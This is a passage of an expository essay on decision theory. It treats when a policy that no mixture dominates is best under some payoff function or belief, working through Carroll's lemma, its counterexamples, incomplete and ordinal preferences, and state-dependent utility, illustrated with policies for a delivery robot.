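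With several people, an undominated policy need not be anyone's favourite. Suppose two departments share the robot. The mailroom's *c* lies strictly between 1 and 1.2 and the laboratory's strictly between 3 and 4, so the mailroom always likes A best and the laboratory always likes B best. Take *c* = 1.1 for the mailroom and *c* = 3.5 for the laboratory, and weight the two departments equally.

| Policy | Mailroom, *c* = 1.1 | Laboratory, *c* = 3.5 | Sum |
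|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.7 | −0.5 | 6.2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 4.24 | 0.4 | 4.64 |
| D | 6.35 | 2.75 | 9.1 |

D has the highest sum, so it is Pareto efficient for these functions and undominated. The equal weights do not imply that the departments matter equally, because doubling all of one department's payoffs would change what a weight of 1 means without changing any of that department's choices.

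Carroll thinks his theorem justifies using undominatedness as the test of efficiency when preferences are only partly known. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) gives a reason for doubt. It considers a planner who knows only how people rank objects, and it calls an allocation "ambiguously efficient" if it is efficient for some payoff functions that fit the rankings and "unambiguously efficient" if it is efficient for all of them. An ambiguously efficient allocation may be inefficient for the payoff functions people actually have. This concern is fair. D is best at *c* = 2, but if the true value is 3, the owners lose half a delivery per shift by choosing D instead of B. However, the stricter test would reject every policy on the menu for a single owner who knows only that *c* is between 1 and 4, because none is best throughout that range.

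### Finding one payoff function for all rivals

In the proof, Carroll writes a lottery as a list of probabilities and a payoff function as a list of payoffs, with one entry per alternative. The expected payoff is then *u* · *v*, the sum of the products of matching entries. The core of the argument is a geometric result, his Lemma 5:

Let *U* and *V* be nonempty convex sets, with *U* relatively open and *V* a polyhedron (a shape with finitely many flat faces), and let *v*₀ be a point of *V*. Suppose that for every *v* in *V* there is a *u* in *U* with *u* · (*v* − *v*₀) ≤ 0. Then some single *u* in *U* satisfies *u* · (*v* − *v*₀) ≤ 0 for every *v* in *V*.

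The assumption allows *u* to depend on *v*, but the conclusion gives a single *u* that works for every *v*. The lemma therefore swaps the quantifiers whose order distinguishes "undominated" from "potentially optimal".

To get from the lemma to the theorem, let *V* be the set of all lotteries and *v*₀ the undominated lottery *L*. Let *U* contain every sum λ₁*u*₁ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ of plausible functions with positive weights. This set is convex and relatively open because each *U*ᵢ is. Take any lottery *v*. If some person has a plausible function under which *v* is worse than *L*, a large enough weight on that person makes the sum lower for *v*. Otherwise, since *v* does not dominate *L*, some choice of plausible functions makes everyone indifferent between *v* and *L*, and their sum is equal for both. Either way the lemma's assumption holds, so the lemma gives the required functions and weights.

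Carroll proves the lemma by contradiction. Let *W* be the set of all payoff functions, plausible or not, for which *v*₀ is best in *V*, and suppose that *U* and *W* share no function. Both sets are convex, so a hyperplane separates them. This gives a direction *x*, which one can think of as a shift of probability between alternatives, such that *u* · *x* ≤ 0 for every *u* in *U* and *w* · *x* ≥ 0 for every *w* in *W*. Moving from *v*₀ in the direction −*x* therefore never lowers the payoff under a plausible function and never raises it under a function in *W*.

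Suppose first that every step from *v*₀ along −*x*, however short, leaves *V*. Carroll then finds a hyperplane through *v*₀ such that all of *V* lies on it or to one side, and −*x* points strictly to the other side. The payoff function that increases at right angles to this hyperplane, away from *V*, makes *v*₀ best in *V*, so it belongs to *W*. But a step along −*x* raises it, which is a contradiction. This part of the proof requires *V* to have finitely many faces, which is why there must be finitely many alternatives.

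Suppose instead that some step along −*x* ends at a point *v* inside *V*. No plausible function ranks *v* below *v*₀, and by the lemma's assumption at least one does not rank it above *v*₀, so that function ranks the two equally. Because *U* is relatively open, one can adjust this function slightly in either direction, and one of the two adjusted functions ranks *v* below *v*₀, again a contradiction. The adjustment would not break the tie if every plausible function ranked the two points equally, so Carroll first treats the case where this cannot happen and then reduces the general case to it by a projection.

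The robot example illustrates the direction *x* when the lemma's assumption fails. Suppose the owners learn that *c* is between 3 and 4. D is best only when *c* is between 4/3 and 8/3, so *U* and *W* do not overlap. The direction *x* that separates them is the step from D to B. This step gives up 4 deliveries to avoid 1.5 breakages, which is a gain if *c* is above 8/3 and a loss if it is below. B is on the menu and is better than D for every plausible *c*, so B dominates D.

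### Gaps and missing edges

Carroll gives a counterexample for each condition. For convexity, suppose there is one person and two alternatives, *r* and *s*, and the planner knows only that the person is not indifferent between them. No lottery dominates the even one, because any other lottery makes either *r* or *s* less likely, and some plausible function gives that alternative the higher payoff. But a person who is not indifferent would rather have one of the alternatives for certain, so no plausible function makes the even lottery best. The proof fails at the step that separates *U* from *W*. Only functions with equal payoffs make the even lottery best, and they form a line with plausible functions on both sides, so no hyperplane can separate the line from the plausible functions.

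The same thing can happen to a policy that involves no randomising. Suppose the owners learn that breakages are either a nuisance, with *c* below 4/3, or a serious matter, with *c* above 8/3. D is now never best, but it is still undominated. Any mixture's advantage over D is linear in *c*, so a mixture that beat D on both sides of the gap would also beat it at *c* = 2, where D is better than everything else by at least 1. Allowing the values in between would make D potentially optimal again. Convexity is therefore a substantive assumption about value, that any compromise between two plausible views is also plausible. An owner who thinks only the extremes are defensible has reason to reject it.

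In an example from Carlier and Dana's *Pareto optima and equilibria when preferences are incompletely known* (2012), two people share a risky sum of money. The first person's degree of risk aversion is known. The second's is known only to be a number θ between 1/2 and 2, with a standard exponential payoff function for each θ. For any single θ, the efficient arrangements give each person a fixed fraction of the sum, plus or minus a constant. Carlier and Dana average the functions for θ = 2 and θ = 1/2, with weights 1/5 and 4/5, and find the arrangement that is efficient for the average. This arrangement is undominated across the whole range of θ, but it is not efficient for any single θ because each person's share is not a linear function of the sum.

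Carroll's example for relative openness has three alternatives, *r*, *s* and *t*. The plausible functions are those with either *u*(*r*) < *u*(*s*) or *u*(*r*) = *u*(*s*) < *u*(*t*), and they form a convex set. Getting *r* for certain is undominated in his sense. If a rival lottery gives *t* some probability, it is worse than *r* under a function with *u*(*r*) < *u*(*s*) and a very low payoff for *t*. If it gives *t* no probability, it ties with *r* under any plausible function with *u*(*r*) = *u*(*s*). Yet *r* is never best, since *s* beats it under the first kind of function and *t* beats it under the second.

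Here the proof fails in its last step. The separating direction leads from *r* to *s*, and the two tie under some plausible functions. If the set were relatively open, such a function could be adjusted slightly to put *r* ahead of *s*, but here every such adjustment leaves the set. Since *s* is never worse than *r* and sometimes better, it weakly dominates *r*. The example works only because Carroll's definition, for one person, requires a strict advantage under every function.

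Carroll repairs the theorem by strengthening the assumption about the lottery and weakening the one about the sets. Suppose that each *U*ᵢ is only nonempty and convex, and that every lottery other than *L* is strictly worse than *L* for some person under some plausible function. Then the theorem's conclusion still holds. In the last step of the proof, the point *v* must be strictly worse than *v*₀ under some plausible function, which gives the contradiction without any adjustment. For one person, this condition is stronger than necessary. By Cheng and Börgers's theorem, it is enough that nothing weakly dominates *L*, so a policy with an exact duplicate on the menu can still qualify, even though it fails Carroll's condition.

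Including the set's boundary also avoids the counterexample. The set there lacks the boundary functions with *u*(*r*) = *u*(*s*) ≥ *u*(*t*), and *r* is best under all of those. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, works with compact sets of payoff functions, which contain their boundaries, and obtains a result like Carroll's for several people. The result allows infinitely many alternatives and restricted sets of lotteries. However, it uses a weaker notion of efficiency, in which a lottery is dominated only if another is strictly better for every person under every plausible function. The weights in the result may also be zero for some people.

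The two notions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.5, another thinks it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and both care only about expected money. The first could sell the second a ticket for 0.5 that pays 1 if it rains. Each would break even at a probability of 0.5 and gain at every other probability they consider plausible. No bet makes both strictly better off under every plausible probability, because the two ranges share the value 0.5. Carlier and Dana prove that for sets like these, not betting is efficient in Evren's sense exactly when the sets have a point in common. For it to be efficient under the more demanding notion, the interiors of the sets must overlap, which they do not in this example.

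### Undecided agents

So far *c* has had a true value that the planner does not know. The owners might instead have no settled view about how bad a breakage is. Carlier and Dana point out that a set of payoff functions can describe either case. In the second situation, the agent's preferences are incomplete, meaning the agent can compare some lotteries but not others.

Robert Aumann began the study of such preferences in 1962 by looking for a single payoff function that agrees with every comparison the agent makes. If the agent maximises that function, they will not strictly prefer any available option to the one chosen. But, as Evren notes, a single function ranks every pair of lotteries, so it cannot show which pairs the agent is unable to compare. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, used a set of functions instead. They showed that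 for any preference over lotteries that satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory, except perhaps completeness, there is a set of payoff functions such that the agent finds *L*′ at least as good as *L* exactly when every function in the set gives *L*′ at least as high an expected payoff. The set is unique in a sense they define. The most important of the standard axioms is independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportions does not change how they compare.

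Carroll uses this to restate his theorem for people with incomplete preferences. Given a lottery that is undominated for those preferences, he applies the theorem to the relative interior of each person's representing set. This gives each person a complete preference that keeps all their existing strict preferences, and the lottery is Pareto efficient under these complete preferences.

Taking the interior matters because a function at the edge of the set can give equal payoffs to two options that the agent strictly ranks. Suppose the robot's owners allow every *c* from 1 to 4 inclusive, and someone offers a fifth policy with 5 deliveries and 1 breakage. B is better at every *c* above 1 and equal at *c* = 1. The owners strictly prefer B on Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's account, but maximising the payoff at *c* = 1 might lead them to choose the fifth policy. Evren avoids this by studying preferences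 in which one option is strictly better only if it has a higher payoff under every function in a compact set. Maximising any function in the set then never leads an agent to choose an option when a strictly preferred one is available. However, these agents do not strictly prefer B to the fifth policy, even though B is never worse and almost always better. Evren accepts this in exchange for a more tractable theory.

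Randomising can help an undecided agent in a way that it could not help an agent with a belief. Evren describes an academic who must book a restaurant without knowing whether his guest prefers meat or vegetables. He can choose either of two specialists or a compromise, as in the first T/M/B table, and a coin toss between the specialists can be better than the compromise under either taste. Evren reports Yuval Heller's proposal that only options that no mixture dominates should count as rational choices. By that standard the robot's owners must not choose C from the menu A, B, C. The case against C is strongest when the owners judge whole plans in advance and would stick to the result of the toss, because after the toss they are left with A or B, and neither is better than C at every *c*.

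### Mixing two acceptable policies

As with beliefs, a mixture maximises a weighted sum of payoffs only if every policy it might pick does too. Any other mixture of some or all of those policies then also maximises the sum. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) deduces from Carroll's theorem that whether a lottery is undominated depends only on its support, the set of alternatives to which it gives positive probability, and that shrinking the support never makes an undominated lottery dominated.

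On the robot's full menu, A and D tie for best at *c* = 4/3, and B and D tie for best at *c* = 8/3, so every mixture of A and D is undominated, as is every mixture of B and D. A and B never tie for best, and every mixture that gives both of them positive probability is dominated. The undominated mixtures thus form a path from A through D to B. Aziz and colleagues prove that under Carroll's conditions the undominated lotteries are always connected in this way, though they need not form a convex set. The owners may reasonably choose either A or B, but they should not flip a coin to choose between them, because the half-half mixture earns 1 less than D at every value of *c*.

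### Preferences without expected payoffs

Carroll closed by asking for similar results in models other than expected utility. He thought they would need other techniques because his proof depends so heavily on linearity, but Aziz and colleagues found a wider class of preferences for which his lemma is enough. The class comes from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who in 1982 described a person's preferences by a function φ of two lotteries. The value φ(*p*, *q*) is positive if the person prefers *p* to *q*, and its size is the intensity of the preference. The function is skew-symmetric, meaning φ(*p*, *q*) = −φ(*q*, *p*), and bilinear, meaning that its value for a mixture of lotteries in either position is the weighted average of its values for those lotteries. Expected utility is the special case φ(*p*, *q*) = *u*(*p*) − *u*(*q*). Outside that case, preferences can violate independence,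 as people's do in the Allais paradox, and can even be cyclic.

Suppose an unpleasant task may go to Alice, to Bob or to nobody. Alice prefers "Bob" and "nobody" to "Alice", both with intensity 1. Her preference between "Bob" and "nobody" may go either way, but its intensity is below 1. Bob's preferences mirror hers. Then "nobody" dominates a coin toss that gives the task to one of them. Alice's intensity in favour of "nobody" over the coin toss is half of 1 plus half of a number above −1, so it is positive, and the same holds for Bob. Aziz and colleagues report that the undominated lotteries here are those in which at most one of Alice and Bob has a chance of getting the task.

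Their theorem keeps Carroll's conditions, with sets of functions φᵢ in place of sets of payoff functions. A lottery *p* is undominated exactly when there are plausible functions φᵢ and positive weights λᵢ such that, for every lottery *q*,

λ₁φ₁(*q*, *p*) + … + λₙφₙ(*q*, *p*) ≤ 0.

The proof fixes the second lottery at *p*. With *p* fixed, φᵢ(*q*, *p*) is linear in *q*, so it behaves like an ordinary payoff function whose value at *p* is 0. Lemma 5 then applies to the set of weighted sums of these functions.

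Under expected utility, with finitely many alternatives and Carroll's conditions on the sets, every dominated lottery is dominated by some undominated one. Aziz and colleagues show that this can fail when preferences are cyclic. Their example has five outcomes and three people, each of whom always prefers the lottery that is more likely to give the better outcome.

| Person | Ranking, best first |
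|---|---|
| 1 | *j* and *k* equal, then *h*, then *f* and *g* equal |
| 2 | *g*, *j*, *h*, *f*, *k* |
| 3 | *f*, *k*, *h*, *g*, *j* |

The outcome *h* dominates an even lottery over *f* and *g*, since person 1 prefers *h* and the other two are indifferent. For the same reason, an even lottery over *j* and *k* dominates *h*. But the lottery over *j* and *k* does not dominate the lottery over *f* and *g*, which gives persons 2 and 3 the better outcome three times out of four. No undominated lottery dominates the one over *f* and *g*. Aziz and colleagues left open whether a chain of improvements always leads from a dominated lottery to an undominated one. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) points out that in this example a chain of two improvements does. An agent with such preferences that accepts each improvement in turn may therefore reach an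 undominated lottery that two of the three people like less than the starting point.

### When a group has to form one view

Carroll's planner can look for efficient lotteries without forming a view for the group. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, ask what the group's view should be when each member has a compact convex set of payoff functions and the group must also have such a set. The usual Pareto principle requires that if every member finds *L* at least as good as *L*′, the group does too. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed in 2015 that, under this principle, every function in the group's set must be a weighted sum of members' functions, one from each member, plus a constant.

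This lets the group discard functions. If every owner of the robot accepts any *c* from 1 to 4, the group may settle on *c* = 2 alone and declare D better than A, even though no single owner can rank the two.

Kurata and Nakamura add a second principle, Pareto\*, under which the group must not find *L* at least as good as *L*′ if no member does. No owner finds D at least as good as A under every *c*, so the group cannot rank D above A. Their main theorem assumes that all the members' functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way, as they do D and C. Pareto\* then holds exactly when, for every choice of one function from each member, the group's set contains a weighted sum of those functions, again up to a constant. If all members have the same set, the group must adopt it, apart from changes of scale, to satisfy both principles. A weaker principle requires only that the group never find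 *L*′ at least as good as *L* when every member strictly prefers *L*. With suitably chosen representing sets, it guarantees only that one function in the group's set is a weighted sum of members' functions.

Neither Pareto nor Pareto\* determines how much weight each member gets, because the weights may be zero for all but one member. In the example of the two departments (now with the ends of their ranges included), a group that adopted the laboratory's set would satisfy both principles. It would always choose B, although A and D are also undominated.

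Kurata and Nakamura's companion paper, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), studies members who have sets of beliefs. The full form of Pareto\* gives no positive result there because it shares a known weakness of the ordinary Pareto principle: people can agree on a choice for incompatible reasons. A weaker version does give a positive result, under which, for every choice of one belief from each member, some belief in the group's set respects that combination.

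## Outcomes that are ranked but not measured

People can often rank outcomes without being able to say how far apart they are. Conitzer (2024) points out in *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games* that almost any student prefers an A to a B and a B to a C. But a student who needs a B to stay on the course should take a project that is sure to earn one, while a student who needs straight As may do better with a project that could earn an A or a C.

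When only the ranking is known, the plausible set contains every increasing payoff function, meaning every function that gives better outcomes higher numbers.

### Dominance under every increasing payoff function

Number the ranks from 1 for the worst outcome to *K* for the best. The expected payoff of a lottery is then

*u*(1) + [*u*(2) − *u*(1)] · P(rank 2 or better) + … + [*u*(*K*) − *u*(*K* − 1)] · P(rank *K*).

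Each term multiplies the size of one step up the ranking by the chance of reaching that step or higher. An increasing payoff function can make the steps any positive size. So one lottery has at least as high an expected payoff as another under every such function exactly when it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each rank or better. If it also gives a higher chance for at least one rank, it first-order stochastically dominates the other. If its chance is lower at some rank, the other lottery has a higher expected payoff under a function that makes nearly all of its rise at that step. Conitzer uses the same simplification and needs to check only payoff functions whose values are all 0 or 1.

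For example, suppose one route delivers a parcel on time with probability 0.5, late with probability 0.3 and broken with probability 0.2, while a second route has probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first route dominates the second because it has a higher chance of on-time delivery (0.5 against 0.4) and a higher chance of late delivery or better (0.8 against 0.7).

When the alternatives are lotteries, a mixture can still dominate one that no single alternative dominates. Suppose one route always delivers late, a second delivers on time with probability 0.4 and otherwise breaks the parcel, and a third delivers on time with probability 0.3, late with 0.2 and broken with 0.5. Neither of the first two routes dominates the third, because the first never delivers on time and the second breaks the parcel more often. But if the robot takes the first route with probability 0.2 and the second otherwise,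 it delivers on time with probability 0.32, late with 0.2 and broken with 0.48, which dominates the third route. Cheng and Börgers treat stochastic dominance as a special case of their theory, and their result for finite menus implies that a lottery that no mixture weakly dominates is best for some increasing payoff function.

Stochastic dominance is a weak requirement on rational choice. According to *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), philosophers and economists generally accept that a rational agent never chooses a stochastically dominated option. John Quiggin's rank-dependent theory and Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory both give up some axioms of expected utility but still satisfy this principle. However, the principle requires known probabilities. Suppose one ticket wins a prize if a fair coin lands heads, and another wins a larger prize if it lands tails. The tails ticket stochastically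 dominates the heads ticket, even though it does worse if the coin lands heads. An agent who thought the coin might be biased towards heads could reasonably prefer the heads ticket.

### Several people with known rankings

The ordinal efficiency welfare theorem extends this to several people. A lottery over alternatives is ordinally efficient if no other lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, when each person compares lotteries by stochastic dominance. By this theorem, a lottery is ordinally efficient exactly when each person can be assigned an increasing payoff function such that the lottery maximises the sum of their expected payoffs. The result follows from Carroll's more general theorem, whose weights can all be 1 here because a positive multiple of an increasing function is also increasing.

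An example from the economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin shows how a familiar procedure can fail this test. Four people must share out four objects, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Two of them rank the objects *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and the other two rank them *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*. They draw a random order, and each in turn takes their favourite of the objects left. Each person then has a 5/12 chance of getting their first choice, 1/12 their second, 5/12 their third and 1/12 their fourth. The first pair could instead toss a coin for *a* and *c*, and the second pair for *b* and *d*. Everyone would then get their first choice with probability 1/2 and otherwise their third. The coin tosses raise the chance of a first choice from 5/12 to 1/2, leave the chance of a first or second choice at 1/2, and remove the risk of a fourth choice.

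All four people should therefore prefer the coin tosses, however they value the objects. If each person's payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the coin tosses give a total of 8, the highest possible, and the random order gives 7⅓.

### Mixtures and an unknown state

When the state is unknown, a ranking and a policy do not determine a lottery without a belief about the state. Pease and Whitmeyer (2025), in *How to Make an Action Better*, study a firm that knows neither its customer's belief nor her payoff function. They warn against testing for stochastic dominance here, since the firm does not know which lotteries the customer thinks she faces. The remaining option is to compare policies state by state.

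Suppose first that each policy leads to one definite outcome in each state. Suppose also that a mixture of policies does at least as well as policy *x* in every state and under every increasing payoff function. For any state, we can choose an increasing payoff function that gives nearly the maximum payoff to *x*'s outcome and anything better, and nearly the minimum to anything worse. A mixture with any chance of a worse outcome would then earn less than *x*. So every policy in the mixture must lead to an outcome at least as good as *x*'s in every state. If the mixture ever does better than *x*, at least one policy in it does too, and that policy alone weakly dominates *x*.

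Mixing can still turn weak dominance into strict dominance. For example, *x* may deliver a parcel late in both of two states, while one rival delivers it on time only in the first state and another only in the second. Each rival only weakly dominates *x*, but an even mixture of the two is better than *x* in both states. However, if no single rival weakly dominates a policy, no mixture of rivals will remove it.

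Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, gave the corresponding theorem for games in which the players know each other's rankings of outcomes but not the payoff functions behind them. For finitely many states and ranks, it can be put as follows:

A policy is best for some increasing payoff function and some full-support belief exactly when no policy on the menu weakly dominates it.

One direction carries over from the theorem for known payoffs. The other has a short proof that constructs a payoff function and a belief for any policy *x* that nothing on the menu weakly dominates. Suppose there are *m* states, and let ε be a positive number below 1/*m*. The step up to rank *k* is worth ε^*k*. Each state has weight ε^(−*k*), where *k* is the rank of the outcome that *x* leads to in that state. Dividing the weights by their total gives the belief.

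Now compare *x* with a rival, using the weights before division:

- In a state where the rival's outcome is worse than *x*'s, the rival loses at least the step up to rank *k*, which is worth ε^*k*. After weighting, the loss is at least 1.
- In a state where the rival's outcome is better, it gains at most ε^(*k*+1) + ε^(*k*+2) + …, which is ε^(*k*+1)/(1 − ε). After weighting, the gain is at most ε/(1 − ε).

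A rival that does worse than *x* in some state can do better in at most *m* − 1 others, so its total gain is at most (*m* − 1)ε/(1 − ε). This is below 1 because ε is below 1/*m*, so the loss in even one state is larger than the total gain. A rival that never does worse than *x* either weakly dominates it, which the theorem's assumption rules out, or has outcomes of the same rank in every state and ties with it. Therefore *x* is at least as good as every rival.

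With two states, three ranks and ε = 1/4, the construction gives payoffs, multiplied by 64, of 0 for a broken parcel, 4 for a late one and 5 for one on time. The policy to support delivers on time on a dry floor (rank 3) and late on a wet one (rank 2), so the weights are 64 for dry and 16 for wet. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a belief of 0.8 for dry and 0.2 for wet.

| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor | Expected payoff |
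|---|---|---|---|
| Policy to support | on time | late | 4.8 |
| First rival | late | on time | 4.2 |
| Second rival | broken | on time | 1.0 |

The agent in this proof can have extreme payoffs. With ten states and ten ranks, the step from second-best to best is worth less than a hundred-millionth of the step from worst to second-worst. More moderate payoffs may also support the policy, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

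If beliefs may rule out some states, a weakly dominated policy can still be best. A policy is best under some belief if there is a non-empty set of states on which no rival weakly dominates it, since the proof then gives a belief concentrated on that set. Only policies that are weakly dominated on every non-empty set of states, possibly by different rivals on different sets, are never best. *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (2010) calls these policies "inherently dominated" and attributes the notion to a 1990 paper by Börgers. Börgers also proved that deleting inherently dominated strategies round by round leaves the same strategies whatever the order of deletion.

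Other writers call the same idea B-dominance. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, points out that experimenters could use it to check whether subjects behave rationally without assuming anything about their attitudes to risk. He argues that measuring those attitudes first might not help, because people may treat risk differently in a game against other people than in a lottery set by the experimenter.

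### What risk attitude changes

In the T/M/B tables, the case against the compromise policy M depended on its payoff, and even a small error in the payoffs can matter. Conitzer gives two versions of a game in which a player ranks the nine outcomes in the same order in both versions. The rows are this player's strategies and the columns are the other player's.

| Strategy | Left | Centre | Right |
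|---|---|---|---|
| Top, both versions | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Middle, first version | 7.8 | 9.1 | 6 |
| Middle, second version | 7.9 | 9.2 | 6 |
| Bottom, first version | 8.1 | 8.8 | 7 |
| Bottom, second version | 8.2 | 8.9 | 7 |

In the second version, an even mixture of Middle and Bottom earns 8.05, 9.05 and 6.5, so it strictly dominates Top. In the first version, the mixture earns 7.95, 8.95 and 6.5, and Top is best if the other player is equally likely to choose Left or Centre. Someone who knows only the ranking can't reject Top, because Middle is worse than Top against Left and Bottom is worse than Top against Centre. That conclusion is less informative than the one in the second version, but an error of 0.1 in the payoffs can't change it.

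Curello and colleagues showed that greater risk aversion in each state can only enlarge the undominated set. They also show that a change to the payoffs never adds a policy to this set, in any finite problem, if and only if it transforms the payoffs separately in each state by a convex and strictly increasing function. Such a change makes the agent less risk-averse or leaves its risk attitude unchanged. The result holds for both weak and strict dominance.

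The curvature of a payoff transformation can affect whether a mixture dominates a policy. Suppose one policy pays *v* in the first state and *w* in the second, another pays *w* in the first and *v* in the second, and a third pays the average of *v* and *w* in both. No mixture dominates the third policy. But if an increasing transformation is not concave, there are numbers *v* and *w* for which the average of their transformed values is greater than the transformed value of their average. After that transformation, choosing between the first two policies by a fair coin toss dominates the third.

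Changes that mix payoffs across states give no such guarantee. For example, full insurance, which pays each policy its average across the states whichever state occurs, neither always enlarges nor always shrinks the undominated set. Curello and colleagues use the same theorem to show that the number of Pareto efficient options does not always fall when each person starts to care more about what the others want.

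They also prove a version for comparisons with single policies only. In this version, curvature plays no role, because any strictly increasing transformation of the payoffs, applied separately in each state, leaves the undominated set unchanged. This agrees with Börgers's theorem, which refers only to rankings. The proof above explains how the two kinds of dominance are related. It uses the same payoff function for every *x* and varies only the belief. A single sufficiently risk-averse agent could therefore choose any policy that no other single policy weakly dominates, given the right belief. Comparisons with mixtures rule out no additional policies for that agent.

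Real agents may be close to this limit in some settings. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) simulated 10,000 games with random payoffs, using a degree of risk aversion that Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang had estimated for games of this kind. Allowing mixtures made little difference to how often repeated elimination of dominated strategies led to a single outcome, or to how many strategies a player had left on average. However, random payoff tables lack the structure of a real decision, so these results don't show that mixtures are unimportant for complete plans.

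A choice that is dominated without a fallback is still dominated when the agent has one the observer doesn't know about, such as a job offer, as long as better outcomes remain strictly better. In separate work, Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) show that gaining an outside option makes behaviour less risk-averse, since the agent has some protection against bad outcomes. Lower risk aversion, in turn, shrinks the undominated set.

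Even partial knowledge of risk attitude can help an observer. In Pease and Whitmeyer's leading example, two car makers compete for a customer, and each car's monetary value to her depends on whether she drives in the city or on the highway. Suppose the first maker's car is worth 10 in the city and 2 on the highway, and the rival's is worth 4 and 6. The first maker considers a new design worth 7 and 4, halfway between the two cars in each state. Their main theorem implies that any risk-averse customer who would have chosen the old design over the rival's car would also choose the new one, whatever she believes about where she will drive. For this to hold in general, the new design must be better than the rival's car in every state where the old one was, and it must be worth at least a weighted average of the two in every state, with the same weights throughout.

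This rule fails for a customer who likes risk. If her payoff is the square of the money value, she prefers the old design to the rival's car when the probability of highway driving is below about 0.72, but prefers the new design to the rival's car only when it is below about 0.62. Pease and Whitmeyer prove that, without any assumption about risk attitude, the new design must be at least as good in every state as the old design or as the rival's car. This condition depends only on how the cars rank in each state, not on averages of money.

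### When part of the ranking is missing

Börgers's theorem relies on a complete ranking of outcomes. It fails in the following constructed example because the ranking has a gap. The robot's owners agree that a dented parcel is better than a broken one, and that blocking a fire door for a minute is better than blocking it for an hour. They have never compared damage to parcels with blocked doors. The worst outcome is to break a parcel and block the door for an hour. The owners have no settled belief about whether the building is occupied or empty.

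| Policy | Building occupied | Building empty |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | parcel broken | door blocked for an hour |
| *g*₁ | parcel broken | parcel dented |
| *g*₂ | door blocked for a minute | door blocked for an hour |
| *g*₃ | parcel dented | worst outcome |
| *g*₄ | worst outcome | door blocked for a minute |

When outcomes are only partially ranked, stochastic dominance uses upper sets. An upper set is a set of outcomes that, if it contains an outcome, also contains every better one. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) states that one lottery is at least as good as another under every increasing payoff function exactly when it gives every upper set at least as high a probability as the other does.

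No mixture dominates *f*, even weakly. When the building is occupied, *f* is certain to end in a broken parcel. The outcomes "broken" and "dented" form an upper set, so a dominating mixture must also be certain to end in one of them, which rules out *g*₂ and *g*₄. When the building is empty, the two blocked-door outcomes form an upper set in the same way, which rules out *g*₁ and *g*₃ and leaves only *f* itself.

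Yet no belief and increasing payoff function together make *f* best. Suppose first that both states have positive probability. *f* and *g*₁ differ only when the building is empty, so for *f* to do at least as well, an hour's blockage must be worth at least as much as a dented parcel. *f* and *g*₂ differ only when it is occupied, so a broken parcel must be worth at least as much as a minute's blockage. Together with the known comparisons, these give

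hour ≥ dented > broken ≥ minute > hour,

which is impossible. If the owners are certain that the building is occupied, *g*₃ is better than *f*, and if they are certain that it is empty, *g*₄ is. These last two policies are on the menu to close that loophole. Without them, owners who were certain of one state could choose *f*.

So *f* is undominated but never best. This can happen only because the owners know neither the belief nor the payoff function. If they knew that the building was occupied with probability *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, they could pick *g*₁ with probability *q* and *g*₂ otherwise. Overall, this mixture would damage a parcel with probability *q* and block the door with probability 1 − *q*, just as *f* does, but some parcels would only be dented and some blockages would last only a minute. It would therefore beat *f* under every increasing payoff function. But no single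 mixture works for every belief. If the owners instead knew the payoff function but not the belief, some mixture would dominate *f*, by the finite theorem for known payoffs, because *f* is never best for any belief. That mixture would depend on the payoff function.

Some will deny that owners who know *q* must reject *f*. Whether the building is occupied or empty, these owners can't say that the mixture's prospects are better than what *f* gives them, because those prospects include outcomes they have never compared with *f*'s. The case for the mixture depends on judging the whole lottery in advance, and some philosophers who accept incomplete preferences deny that this judgement should override the comparison in each state.

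### Why beliefs and payoff functions do not combine

The separation proofs require a convex set of cases. The set of beliefs and the set of increasing payoff functions are each convex, but a belief and a payoff function together affect expected payoffs only through the products *q*(*s*)*u*(*o*), the probability of state *s* times the payoff of outcome *o*. The set of possible lists of these products is not convex, because the average of two lists usually can't be produced by a single belief and a single payoff function.

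The example shows what can go wrong. Take these two views:

- The building is certainly occupied. A broken parcel is worth 10, a dented one 11, an hour's blockage 1, a minute's blockage 2 and the worst outcome 0.
- The building is certainly empty. An hour's blockage is worth 10, a minute's 11, a broken parcel 1, a dented one 2 and the worst outcome 0.

If the owners average the products, *f* does best, earning 10, while *g*₁ and *g*₂ earn 6 each and *g*₃ and *g*₄ earn 5.5 each. But this average corresponds to an even belief with different payoff functions for occupied and empty buildings. If the owners instead average the beliefs and the payoff functions separately, a broken parcel and an hour's blockage are both worth 5.5, and a dented parcel and a minute's blockage are both worth 6.5. Then *f* earns 5.5, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ earn 6 each.

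A state-dependent utility is a payoff function that may value the same outcome differently in different states. Allowing such functions restores the theorem for any partial ranking with finitely many states, outcomes and policies. Each list now contains one number for each combination of state and outcome, and the numbers within each state must respect the ranking. The set of these lists is convex, because an average of two lists that respect the ranking also respects it, and relatively open, because any list close enough to one that respects the ranking does too. Carroll's geometric lemma then gives a single list under which an undominated policy is best.

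### What state-dependent payoffs cost

State-dependent payoffs are easy to defend in the robot's case, because a blocked fire door hardly matters unless people are inside. *f* damages a parcel to keep the door clear when the building is occupied, and blocks the door to protect the parcel when the building is empty. This is a sensible policy for owners who hold that view. They could express the same view by describing outcomes more fully, so that "door blocked with people inside" and "door blocked with nobody inside" are different outcomes with different payoffs.

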